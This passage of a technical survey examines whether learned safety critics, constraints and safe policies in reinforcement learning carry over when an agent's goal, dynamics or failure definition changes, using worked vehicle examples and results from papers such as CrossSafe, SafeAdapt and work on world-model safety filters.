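Work from 2025 and 2026 uses larger systems but rarely changes only the goal. Mani and colleagues' transfer from pressing buttons to reaching a position also moved the costly states. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one safety critic and one fallback policy for five tasks with two-armed robots. The critic learns the margin V, which contains no task reward. They trained on four robot models and tested on a fifth, where the filter reduced collisions, but the tasks were the same ones used in training.

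The closest evidence for the central claim comes from tests that change the policy but keep the goal. In the CarGoal1 experiment with an unfamiliar policy, DEA-RRL's filter preserved far more of the return than Recovery RL's. Changing the goal would also change the policy, so one would expect a similar gap. A direct test would freeze both kinds of critic, change only the reward, and compare each critic's values with the failures that follow. This test would take little compute in Safety Gym.

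Policies seem to carry safety over to new tasks less well than safety estimates do. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate a teacher on some tasks and tested them on others. In a simulated quadcopter and in an office-software benchmark for language models, agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably less well. For a class of linear control problems, they also prove that the best controller can change more sharply with the task when it must withstand disturbances. A least-risk function avoids this difficulty because it doesn't take the goal as an input, though the policy behind the filter still has to learn the new task.

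A reused network can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to what it estimates. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) took a critic pre-trained to estimate success on 64 robot tasks and tested it on unseen scenes and objects. It started well ahead of a new critic, but lost its lead within one round of training and then did worse than the new one. The paper suggests that the network may have lost some of its ability to learn. The result doesn't carry over directly to safety critics, because safety, unlike success, need not depend on the goal. But it is a reason to compare a transferred safety critic with a new one instead of assuming the transferred one is better.

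### Valid everywhere, learned only where there was data

The proof at the start of this section applies to the exact function. A network approximates that function only where it has training data, and the source task's goal determines where that data is collected.

Suppose the vehicle's first destination is in the valley, so it always takes the detour and never reaches a ledge. The least risk of driving fast on the second ledge is 0.3 both before and after the company moves the destination, but the network has no data from the ledges and extrapolates from other roads. A few visits don't help much. Two fast crossings both end safely with probability 0.7², or 49%, and a critic trained on only those two would estimate the risk as 0. The probability that ten crossings all end safely is below 3%.

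SQRL's theorem assumes coverage, but Srinivasan and colleagues say they don't rely on this assumption in their experiments. Coverage is doubtful there, because a robot that has practised running at 0.3 metres per second has spent little time at 0.4, and a hand that has practised quarter turns has rarely held the cube at the new angle. Poor coverage may partly explain the excessive caution on the cube task, although pessimism left over from early training would have the same effect. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further study of unfamiliar inputs to the critic.

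Nakamura and colleagues added task runs to their training data, but these runs fill such a gap for only one goal because they came from a single, fixed task policy. A robot that later has to pour from the bag instead of lifting it would make movements that the data don't contain.

An agent that is already careful in the source task produces few examples of danger, which makes coverage worse. Grbic and Risi avoided this by pairing the instinct with a policy that ignored hazards and by packing 24 hazards into a tight grid around the starting point. Their source task also contained the buttons and the box from the later tasks, which served no purpose there, so the instinct could learn to ignore them before they mattered. If a critic's sensors register the goal and the goal then changes, the network receives readings it has never seen, even though the true minimum risk hasn't changed. Leaving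 goal sensors out of the critic's input removes that problem when they have no bearing on danger.

Least risk is the same for every goal, which makes coverage easier to build up. One critic can learn from all of an agent's tasks at once, and each new destination adds data from another part of the map. A critic for the task policy can also reuse old recordings, because they show how the world responds to each action, but it has to recompute its values whenever the policy changes. To preserve coverage, Zhang and colleagues also keep old steps from near the edge of safety, because a competent agent seldom returns there to collect new ones.

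## When the dynamics or the definition of failure changes

The least risk of a state depends on the vehicle, though not on its goal. A car at speed v that brakes at a metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 25 m with good brakes (a = 8) and 50 m with worn ones (a = 4). Suppose an obstacle blocks the whole road 40 m ahead, and hitting it counts as failure for either car. The first car can stop with 15 m to spare, so the least risk of its state is 0. The second car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if it brakes at once, so the least risk of its state is 1.

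An old estimate errs in a predictable direction if one car can do everything the other can. The better car can copy the worse one, so the lowest risk it can achieve is never higher than the worse car's. A filter designed for good brakes would not brake until the obstacle was 25 m away, and a car with worn brakes would then hit it at 14 m/s. A filter designed for worn brakes would stop the better car 25 m earlier than necessary, which only loses time.

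Engineers who expect such changes can make the vehicle's abilities an input to the filter. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) trains a network that takes the control limits and the state as inputs and outputs the safety margin V. In one simulation, a vehicle is fleeing a pursuer when an engine fault cuts its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. The pursuer can now force a collision from a state that was safe a moment before. With the new limit as input, the filter makes the vehicle evade as hard as it can until the engine recovers, and it narrowly escapes. With the old limit, the filter lets the vehicle head for its goal and reacts too late to prevent a collision. Training took an hour and a quarter, hardly longer than for one fixed limit. But the method covers only changes that engineers can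 foresee, express as numbers and measure while the vehicle is moving.

### Learning what to avoid from safe demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the failure set. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer what to avoid from the rewards that an expert who never fails passes up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two routes over a river, with a lion on the shorter one. The expert takes the longer route, so a learner that knows only the reward for arriving quickly can conclude that something is wrong with the shorter one.

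*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this idea into a search. The method requires the dynamics and the cost of each route. It samples routes that the vehicle could have taken at a lower cost than the expert's. Each must contain at least one forbidden cell, while the expert's route contains none. A 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵ possible maps of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations left 256 of these maps possible, and the lower-cost routes reduced the number to 3.

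Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network for the same purpose without giving it the dynamics. Their expert was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. They then used the learned constraint to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple "Point" robot with a different goal, and both reached expert-level reward. Two simpler methods also learned constraints that prevented violations, but these were so restrictive that the robots got less reward than an agent trained without any constraint.

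*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) aims for similar reuse on objects with new physical properties. It splits the reward inferred from demonstrations into a task-specific part and a remainder that doesn't depend on the task. However, a constraint that doesn't depend on the task's goal can still depend on the dynamics.

### Why the learned constraint is too large

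*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set Φ. The tube contains Φ and every other state from which failure is inevitable.

They first show that demonstrations can't distinguish between Φ and the tube. An expert who never enters Φ never enters the tube either, because every path from the tube leads to Φ. The converse also holds, because Φ is part of the tube. The rules "avoid Φ" and "avoid the tube" therefore permit the same policies, so the best policy is the same under both, whatever the reward.

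The next step shows why the algorithm settles on the tube. A learner trains without any constraint, and a classifier then compares the states it visits with those the expert visits. The best classifier gives a state s the score

c(s) = ln(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.7. If only the learner ever visits the state, the score is infinite and the state counts as unsafe. A safe driver with worn brakes is never 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so this state gets the same infinite score as the crash.

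The proof assumes that the solver is exact and that an entropy bonus makes the learner visit every state and the expert visit every state outside the tube. Real experts don't explore that thoroughly, so the classifier can't distinguish a safe side street that the expert never had a reason to use from a doomed state. Demonstrations with many destinations reduce this problem because they cover more of the map.

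Qadri and colleagues define the tube for the worst possible disturbance. If disturbances are random instead, an expert whose probability of failure must be 0 avoids every supercritical state, not only the dead ends. The learned constraint would then include the bridge that collapses in 1% of crossings.

They tested the result with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and the other by up to 0.7, with the same limits on their turning rates. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could therefore back away at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it, while the other could back away at only 0.1.

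Qadri and colleagues computed both tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states, then learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each car's learned constraint resembled its tube. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations rarely covered. The evidence is limited to one simple kind of vehicle and three training runs per car, but it agrees with the proof.

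This also explains why the method could seem to recover the failure set in earlier work. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies often use agile robots, whose tube is hardly larger than Φ. In the transfer to the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues also gave the network only the position as input. A constraint on position can't express "too fast at 40 m", because a slower car passes the same spot safely.

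Chou and colleagues can separate failed states from doomed ones because their method is given the dynamics. If the grid is fine enough, the true failure set is among the maps that fit the data, so any cell marked forbidden in all of those maps must belong to the failure set. But the method can confirm that a cell is forbidden only if it lies within one time step's travel of the failure set's edge. A route to a deeper cell passes through other forbidden cells first, so it doesn't show that the deeper cell is forbidden.

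### Reusing the constraint in training or as an alarm

The larger set is useful for an agent with the same dynamics as the expert, because the agent gets a penalty as soon as it makes the fatal mistake instead of seconds later when it crashes. Qadri and colleagues argue that this should reduce the number of samples needed to find a good policy, although they didn't measure the reduction. The method also estimates the tube without requiring anyone to specify Φ.

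When the dynamics change, the result depends on how the engineer uses the constraint. The table shows what happens when constraints learned from one car are applied to the other, at 20 m/s.

| Constraint learned with | Applied to | As a rule during new training | As an alarm without new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good brakes | Worn brakes | no unnecessary caution | 25 m too late |
| Worn brakes | Good brakes | too cautious | 25 m too early |

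Even a tube computed for the wrong car prevents failure when used as a training rule, provided the agent obeys it, because every tube contains the failure set Φ. The car with worn brakes learns by driving that it must start braking 50 m before the obstacle to stay out of the forbidden set, which it could not learn if the tube were used only as an alarm.

Qadri and colleagues claim that the training rule also becomes too cautious when it moves from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. But they assume that the tubes are nested, and under that assumption the claim doesn't follow. A less agile car that can avoid failure can stay outside its own tube forever, and therefore outside the smaller tube of the more agile car. The rule is too cautious only if it forbids states from which the new car could have avoided failure. Such a rule can even make the task impossible, for example if the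 forbidden states block the only road.

To recover Φ itself, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. If two cars differ only in their brakes, this just gives the tube of the car with better brakes. The result is closer to Φ if one demonstrator is very agile, or if the demonstrators' abilities complement each other, as when one car has good brakes and another has good steering.

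### Safety values from a wrong world model

The safety critic for the robot arm with the bag of sweets was trained on predictions from a world model, a model of the dynamics learned from camera images. The world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. If a world model predicts that the car brakes at 8 m/s² when it really brakes at 4, even a critic that is perfect for the model can classify a state as safe when the real car can't stop in time.

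Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, find weaknesses in two existing warning signals. UNISafe trains several predictors and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree, but predictors trained on the same data can make the same mistake. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts the filter's threshold when the critic's value differs from its training target. The value and the target both depend on what the critic learned from the world model, so they can agree even when the model is wrong.

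Cao and Bansal define the error e as the size of the difference between the latent state the model predicts and the one observed through the cameras one step later. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius q around its next prediction, searches for the lowest safety value within that radius, and hands control to the fallback policy if this value is too low. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter intervenes rarely.

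An adaptive rule sets the radius so that about 20% of errors exceed it. The radius is the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors, with α_t starting at 0.2. When an error exceeds the radius, α_t falls by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. Otherwise, α_t rises by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The radius also has a fixed maximum, which keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

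The theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used for a simulated robot arm, it gives at least a 95% probability that the share of steps with such errors is at most 0.3 + 17/T over T steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. The theorem also assumes that new journeys resemble those used for calibration, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

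In their first test, Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the example they analyse, the UNISafe and ACoFi signals barely changed and the car collided. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

A simulated arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe treats unfamiliar states as unsafe.

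They also did 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four filters was tested on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions. When the recorded actions jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while ACoFi and a filter without adaptation prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The arm replayed fixed actions, so these runs don't show whether a task policy could have finished the job after an intervention.

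Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and doesn't guarantee safety. It helps on a slippery road because the model's prediction error appears before the emergency. With worn brakes, no such error appears while the car cruises, since the model is wrong only about braking. If the filter first brakes 25 m from the obstacle, the error appears when the car can no longer stop. The method also leaves the critic unchanged, so the critic's longer-range predictions are still based on the old dynamics.

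### Changing what counts as failure

Now suppose the car stays the same but the definition of failure changes. Past recordings still show correctly how the car moves, but someone has to relabel the recorded states. The least risk can change even in states whose own label stays the same. For example, if workers move the obstacle from 40 m to 60 m ahead, the car with worn brakes is no longer doomed at 20 m/s, although its present position was never labeled a failure.

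Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, build a filter from a world model that predicts the next latent state, a classifier that recognises failures, and a safety critic that combines the two. The critic needs retraining if either the failure set or the dynamics change. The classifier needs retraining only if the failure set changes, and the world model only if the dynamics change. In their experiments, the world model and the critic each took one to two days to train.

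This division works only while the image encoder stays the same. Tabbara and colleagues found that adjusting the encoder during critic training greatly improved collision avoidance but made the world model unusable, because the latent states no longer had the same meaning.

Adding failures to Φ can never lower the least risk, and removing them can never raise it. But an engineer can't work out the least risk under two rules from a separate filter for each. Suppose one rule forbids hitting an obstacle and the other forbids entering the left lane. The car with worn brakes is 40 m from an obstacle and can't stop in time. Under the first rule alone, it can swerve into the left lane, and under the second alone, it can stay in the right lane because hitting the obstacle doesn't count as a failure. The least risk is 0 under either rule alone, but the car is doomed when both apply. Since each filter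 would still give a risk of 0, the critic has to be trained on both rules together.

Changing the required distance from an obstacle needs no new training. If the margin V is that distance and the company now requires at least 1 m, the new safety value is V − 1. The same policy is still best, because subtracting a constant from every margin doesn't change their order. A least risk of 0 or 1 doesn't include the distance, so the engineer would have to recompute it.

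### Filters that take the constraint as an input

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user show the filter an image of what the robot must avoid. They train the critic on random images from the world model's data, treating the situation in each as the failure to avoid. The critic's margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to that of the image. Plain similarity between latent states predicted danger poorly, so they also train a small network to extract features relevant to the failure, such as an object's position.

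In tests on a simulated car with 50 constraint images, the filter's critic classified states with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed region reached 96.5% on that region, so accepting any image as a constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the extra network, accuracy dropped to 75.5%. From starting positions where safety was possible, the image-based filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for the fixed-region filter's.

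Agrawal and colleagues also changed the size of the forbidden region by adjusting a threshold, without retraining the critic. For radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the filter detected a forbidden region that lay between two of the regions used to train three fixed filters. All three fixed filters missed it.

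The constraint image must still resemble something in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses constraints written in words instead of images. A single critic performed about as well as filters each trained for one constraint, and it handled some new constraints. But it had no guarantee, did worse on constraints unlike those in training, and did not generalise to new types of constraint. As with the vehicle limits in Borquez and colleagues' work, the constraint input helps only within the range of changes that training covered.

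### What survives each kind of change

The table applies when values are exact, failure depends only on the state, and only one part of the task changes. "Recompute" means the old value is no longer guaranteed to be correct in every state.

| Quantity | New goal | New dynamics | New failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure labels | valid | valid | label again |
| Model of the dynamics | valid | learn again | valid |
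| Least risk | valid | recompute; too low if the agent has lost abilities | recompute; too low if the set has grown |
| Constraint learned from safe demonstrations | valid | recompute; too late as an alarm if the agent has lost abilities | needs new demonstrations |
| Policy risk, if the policy stays the same | valid | recompute | recompute |
| Policy risk, if the agent trains again | recompute | recompute | recompute |

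## Transferring safe policies instead of safety estimates

If only the goal changes, an unchanged policy is as risky as before. An agent can therefore transfer policies instead of estimates of danger. It keeps several old policies, records what each tends to cause, and chooses among them when it receives a new goal.

### Scoring old policies on a new goal

Successor features are a record of this kind. An engineer first chooses features of a step that could matter for some goal, such as making a delivery or crossing a ledge at speed. Each goal is a list of weights w, and the reward for a step is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected totals of these features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The policy's value on any goal is then

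Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

The totals don't depend on w, so the agent can score an old policy on a new goal without trying it out. But it has to learn the totals again if the dynamics change, for example when the road ices over.

In the earlier example of the shortcut with two ledges, only driving fast is risky (0.3 per ledge). Suppose one old policy drives fast only on the first ledge and another only on the second. A new goal gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 1 for each ledge the vehicle crosses fast.

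| Policy | Deliveries | Fast crossings | Falls | Value on the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: fast on first ledge only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Old: fast on second ledge only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Slow on both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast on both | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.51 | 1.68 |

Here, a policy's risk is its expected number of falls, so each old policy's successor features can include its risk as an entry.

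The agent combines its old policies through generalised policy improvement, which in each state picks the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy, because the agent can always follow the best one and switches only when another action has a higher value.

On the second ledge, driving fast is worth 1.4 and driving slowly is worth 1. On the first, driving fast and then following the second old policy is worth 1.68, more than any alternative. The combined policy therefore drives fast on both ledges. Its value rises to 1.68, as the rule guarantees. But its risk is 0.51, while neither old policy had a risk above 0.3.

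### Successor features with a penalty for variance

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, tried to make this rule cautious. They replace the expected return with the entropic utility of the return R:

U_β[R] = (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R].

A negative β penalises variance. To apply the approximation to a new goal, the agent stores the covariances of the feature totals as well as their averages.

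They prove that the improvement rule still works for this utility, provided all the tasks share the same dynamics. If every estimate is within ε of the truth and n steps remain, the combined policy falls short of the best old policy by at most 2nε. If the old policies were optimal for their own goals, the combined policy comes within 2n(δ + ε) of the best possible policy, where δ is the largest difference in one-step reward between the new goal and the most similar old one. With 50 steps left, exact estimates and δ = 0.01, it falls short of the best possible policy by at most 1.

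The agent must also score its old policies by the risk-averse utility rather than by expected return. Gimelfarb and colleagues show why with a grid world that has two kinds of trap. Both kinds carry a penalty of 20 in one old task and no penalty in the other, and in the new task only the first kind carries the penalty. Each old policy was optimal for its own task under the risk-averse utility. The agent missed the best risk-averse route when it scored these policies by expected return, but found it by combining parts of the two old routes when it used the utility.

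In a larger grid world, the rewards of three kinds of object changed over 128 successive tasks, while traps with a small chance of ending the episode stayed in place. The risk-averse agent collected less reward than an agent with ordinary successor features, but its failures gradually became rarer, while the other agent's became slightly more common. Gimelfarb and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others, some of them inside zones with random penalties. The risk-averse arm had far fewer failures and usually hovered just outside the zones.

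Variance is an imperfect proxy for danger, however, because unexpectedly high rewards also increase it. An object worth 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4.75. At β = −2, its approximate score is 0.5 − 4.75 = −4.25, so the agent avoids it even though it can't cause a loss. The exact utility of such an object is never negative, and here it is about 0.03.

### Adding a limit on cost

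Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, observed this behaviour in practice. They added objects with a 5% chance of a positive reward to the grid world, and the variance-averse agent left them alone. Their own method keeps reward and safety apart by giving each its own weights on the features. If the cost is falling, the agent takes the action with the highest

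value − λ × risk

under any old policy, where λ is the price of risk.

The right weight λ on risk depends on the goal and the limit. Learning it by trial and error on the new task would defeat the purpose of transfer, so Feng and colleagues estimate it from the old policies. Their algorithm starts with λ = 0 and finds the old policy with the best combined score. It raises λ if that policy breaks the limit, lowers it otherwise, and repeats this in smaller and smaller steps. The weight converges to the best value for random mixtures of the old policies, provided that some mixture meets the limit. On the two ledges, no mixture meets a limit of 0.2 because both old policies have a risk of 0.3, even though the agent could meet it by combining the slow half of each.

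Their main theorem bounds how far the new policy's combined score can be from that of the best policy within the limit. The bound grows with the differences between the old and new goals, the differences between their constraints, the error in λ and the errors in the estimated values. But it doesn't bound the risk itself, as the ledges show. If the limit is 0.3, the correct price is 4/3, and at this price every policy in the table scores 1:

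1 − 0 = 1.4 − 0.3 × 4/3 = 1.68 − 0.51 × 4/3.

An agent with exact values and the exact price may therefore still choose to drive fast on both ledges and exceed the limit.

In three simulated environments, the method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods tested. Estimating λ also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. These results support using the method to reduce failures, but they do not guarantee that the agent will respect the limit.

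### Certifying an updated policy

*SafeAdapt* updates a single policy instead of choosing among several. The update is meant to keep an agent safe if it returns to the old task after training on a new one. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards that exist only in the new task.

In this method, a state is safety-critical if at least one action there may lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and every safety-critical state must also have a safe action. Slide C on the mountain road has no safe action, so the engineer has to declare C unsafe and end the episode there. Ledge B then becomes safety-critical, with "slow" as its safe action.

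A neural-network policy is determined by its parameters, a long list of numbers. The method searches for the largest box around the old parameters within which the agent's most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state. It checks a box by computing the range of action probabilities that parameters inside the box can produce. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after each update the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to the box's edge.

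The check requires the m safe actions in a state to have a total probability above m/(1 + m). The average safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + m), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. The check is stricter than necessary. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the unsafe one fail the check, although the agent would choose a safe action. But training for a higher total isn't enough. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 have a higher safe total, yet the most probable action is unsafe.

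The guarantee holds in finite problems if the old policy passes the check and the agent always takes its most probable action. It doesn't cover random exploration during training, and the box may contain no policy that does well on the new task.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples were in different places. The table compares *SafeAdapt* with ordinary training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important parameters but sets no hard limit on them. The figures are averages over ten runs.

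| Result after training on the new task | Ordinary training | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, old task: critical states with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, old task: safe episodes | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, new task: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: critical states with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: safe episodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
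| Poisoned Apple, new task: reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a few wrong choices were enough to ruin most episodes on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the wrong choices were in states that the agents never reached, so the certificate made no difference to actual violations. The Frozen Lake network also takes the task as an input, which makes it easier to keep its behaviour on the two tasks separate. On a larger 8 × 8 lake, *SafeAdapt* stayed safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

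*SafeAdapt* transfers a policy, but its certificate relies on labels for states and actions that don't depend on the goal. If only the reward changed and the network's inputs stayed the same, the labels would still be correct and the certificate would also cover the new task.

### Why safe behaviour can be harder to learn across tasks

Another approach is to train one policy that takes the task as an input and hope that it behaves safely on tasks it hasn't seen. Slutzky and colleagues argue that this is harder than learning to perform the tasks without regard to safety, even when training on the known tasks goes perfectly.

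They distinguish two kinds of safety. Risk avoidance means never entering a known set of banned states, such as a restricted area. Risk handling means preventing a large loss of reward when something such as a gust of wind disturbs the system.

Their argument concerns the Lipschitz constant of the mapping from tasks to controllers. This constant is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If a learner knows a mapping at points 0.1 apart and uses the value at the nearest known point everywhere else, its error is at most 0.05 when the constant is 1, but can be up to 0.5 when the constant is 10. A mapping with a larger constant therefore usually needs more training tasks.

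A system with one variable shows how safety can make the mapping steeper. The next state is 0.5x + 0.5u + w, where x is the present state, u is the action and w is a disturbance. The reward at each step is −qx² − u². Each task is a value of q between 0 and 1, which sets how important it is to stay near 0. The best controllers have the form u = −kx, so the agent has to learn which k to use for each q.

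A safe controller must do as well as possible under the worst disturbance of a given total size, which here is a long, gentle push in one direction. Under a steady push w, the state settles at w/(0.5 + 0.5k), and each step costs

(q + k²)w² / (0.5 + 0.5k)².

This cost is lowest at k = q, so the safe k rises from 0 to 1 as q does. For a controller that only maximises expected reward under random noise, the best k rises from 0 to just 0.24. The mapping from q to k has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the safe controller and 1/3 for the reward-maximising one.

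Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for many variables. The next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where A, B and D are matrices, and another matrix R sets the cost of acting. The task is again the part of the reward that penalises deviations from 0. Writing ‖A‖ for the most that A can stretch a vector, they show that the safe mapping's constant is at least

α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

times that of the mapping without safety. The theorem has three conditions:

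- ‖A‖ must be small enough, so that deviations die out quickly by themselves.
- The four matrices must be symmetric and commute, which splits the system into separate one-variable problems.
- At least one of the directions that determine α must have non-zero entries in A and D.

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how close a single direction comes to having the slowest decay, the strongest effect from the controls and the lowest penalty on control all at once.

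The factor can be arbitrarily large, but when it is below 1, the theorem no longer shows that the safe mapping is steeper. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the factor is 4.9 for ‖A‖ = 0.05 and 0.69 for ‖A‖ = 0.35. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe mapping, even in random systems that violated the conditions. The theorem covers only risk handling, and it uses steepness as a sign of difficulty without proving how well an agent will learn.

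### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues then measured how well agents learned by copying a teacher. The first experiment used a ten-variable linear system, with 800 training tasks and 200 new ones.

In the second, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target, with 30 targets for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 banned cubes, and another withstood pushes of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

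In the third, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, learned to create and update records in customer-management software. Its teacher, GPT-5.2, was run either with or without a list of safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data. The student never received the list and had to learn the rules from examples of 24 kinds of task. It was then tested on six other kinds.

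| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe (handling) | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoidance) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (handling) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Language model | Safe (both kinds) | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language model | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

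For the first two experiments, the error is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For the language model, it is the share of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's. All the errors on training tasks come from situations the student hadn't practised.

The gap on new tasks is large in all three experiments. It persisted when a network learned the linear controllers directly from 64,000 tasks, with errors of 12.7% for the safe controllers and 0.14% for the others, so more examples of each task would not have closed it.

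But these figures measure how closely a student matches its teacher, not how often it has accidents. A quadcopter that avoids a cube by passing it on the opposite side from its teacher still has a large error. The language model's safe teacher also writes warnings to the user, and a student's warning counts as an error if it has the right content in different words. The two students did almost equally well on familiar kinds of task, so wording can't explain the whole result, but new kinds of task may require new wording.

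### What a separate filter could take over

Slutzky and colleagues compared only whole policies, so their results don't show whether a separate safety filter would avoid the problem. Their definitions suggest that it could help with risk avoidance. The banned cubes stay in place when the target changes, so the set of positions and speeds from which the quadcopter can't avoid them also stays the same. One filter could learn from flights to every target, while the policy learned the unsafe teacher's mapping, which is easier to learn.

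This would prevent collisions, but it wouldn't necessarily get the quadcopter to its target. A policy that flies straight at a cube may hover in front of it, much as the robot arm with the bag of sweets stalled when its filter simply switched to the fallback policy. The policy would still have to learn a way round the cube, and the best route may change abruptly as the target changes.

Risk handling is different, because the loss of reward depends on the goal. In the one-variable system at x = 1, the safe action is −0.2 if q = 0.2 and −1 if q = 1. The state, the dynamics and the possible disturbances are the same in both cases, so no filter that ignores the goal can choose correctly between the two actions. Such a filter could handle only the risk of outright failure, such as a gust blowing the quadcopter into a cube, because that risk can be described without the goal, by the set of states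 in which the quadcopter can stay clear of the cubes whatever the wind does.

The customer-management rules also divide in this way. A program can check whether a phone number has ten digits from what the agent is about to type. It can also check that a warning came immediately before the agent saved personal data, as long as the state includes the agent's last action. But another rule requires a warning if the user's instructions for a new contact include neither a phone number nor an email address, and no program can check that without reading the instructions.
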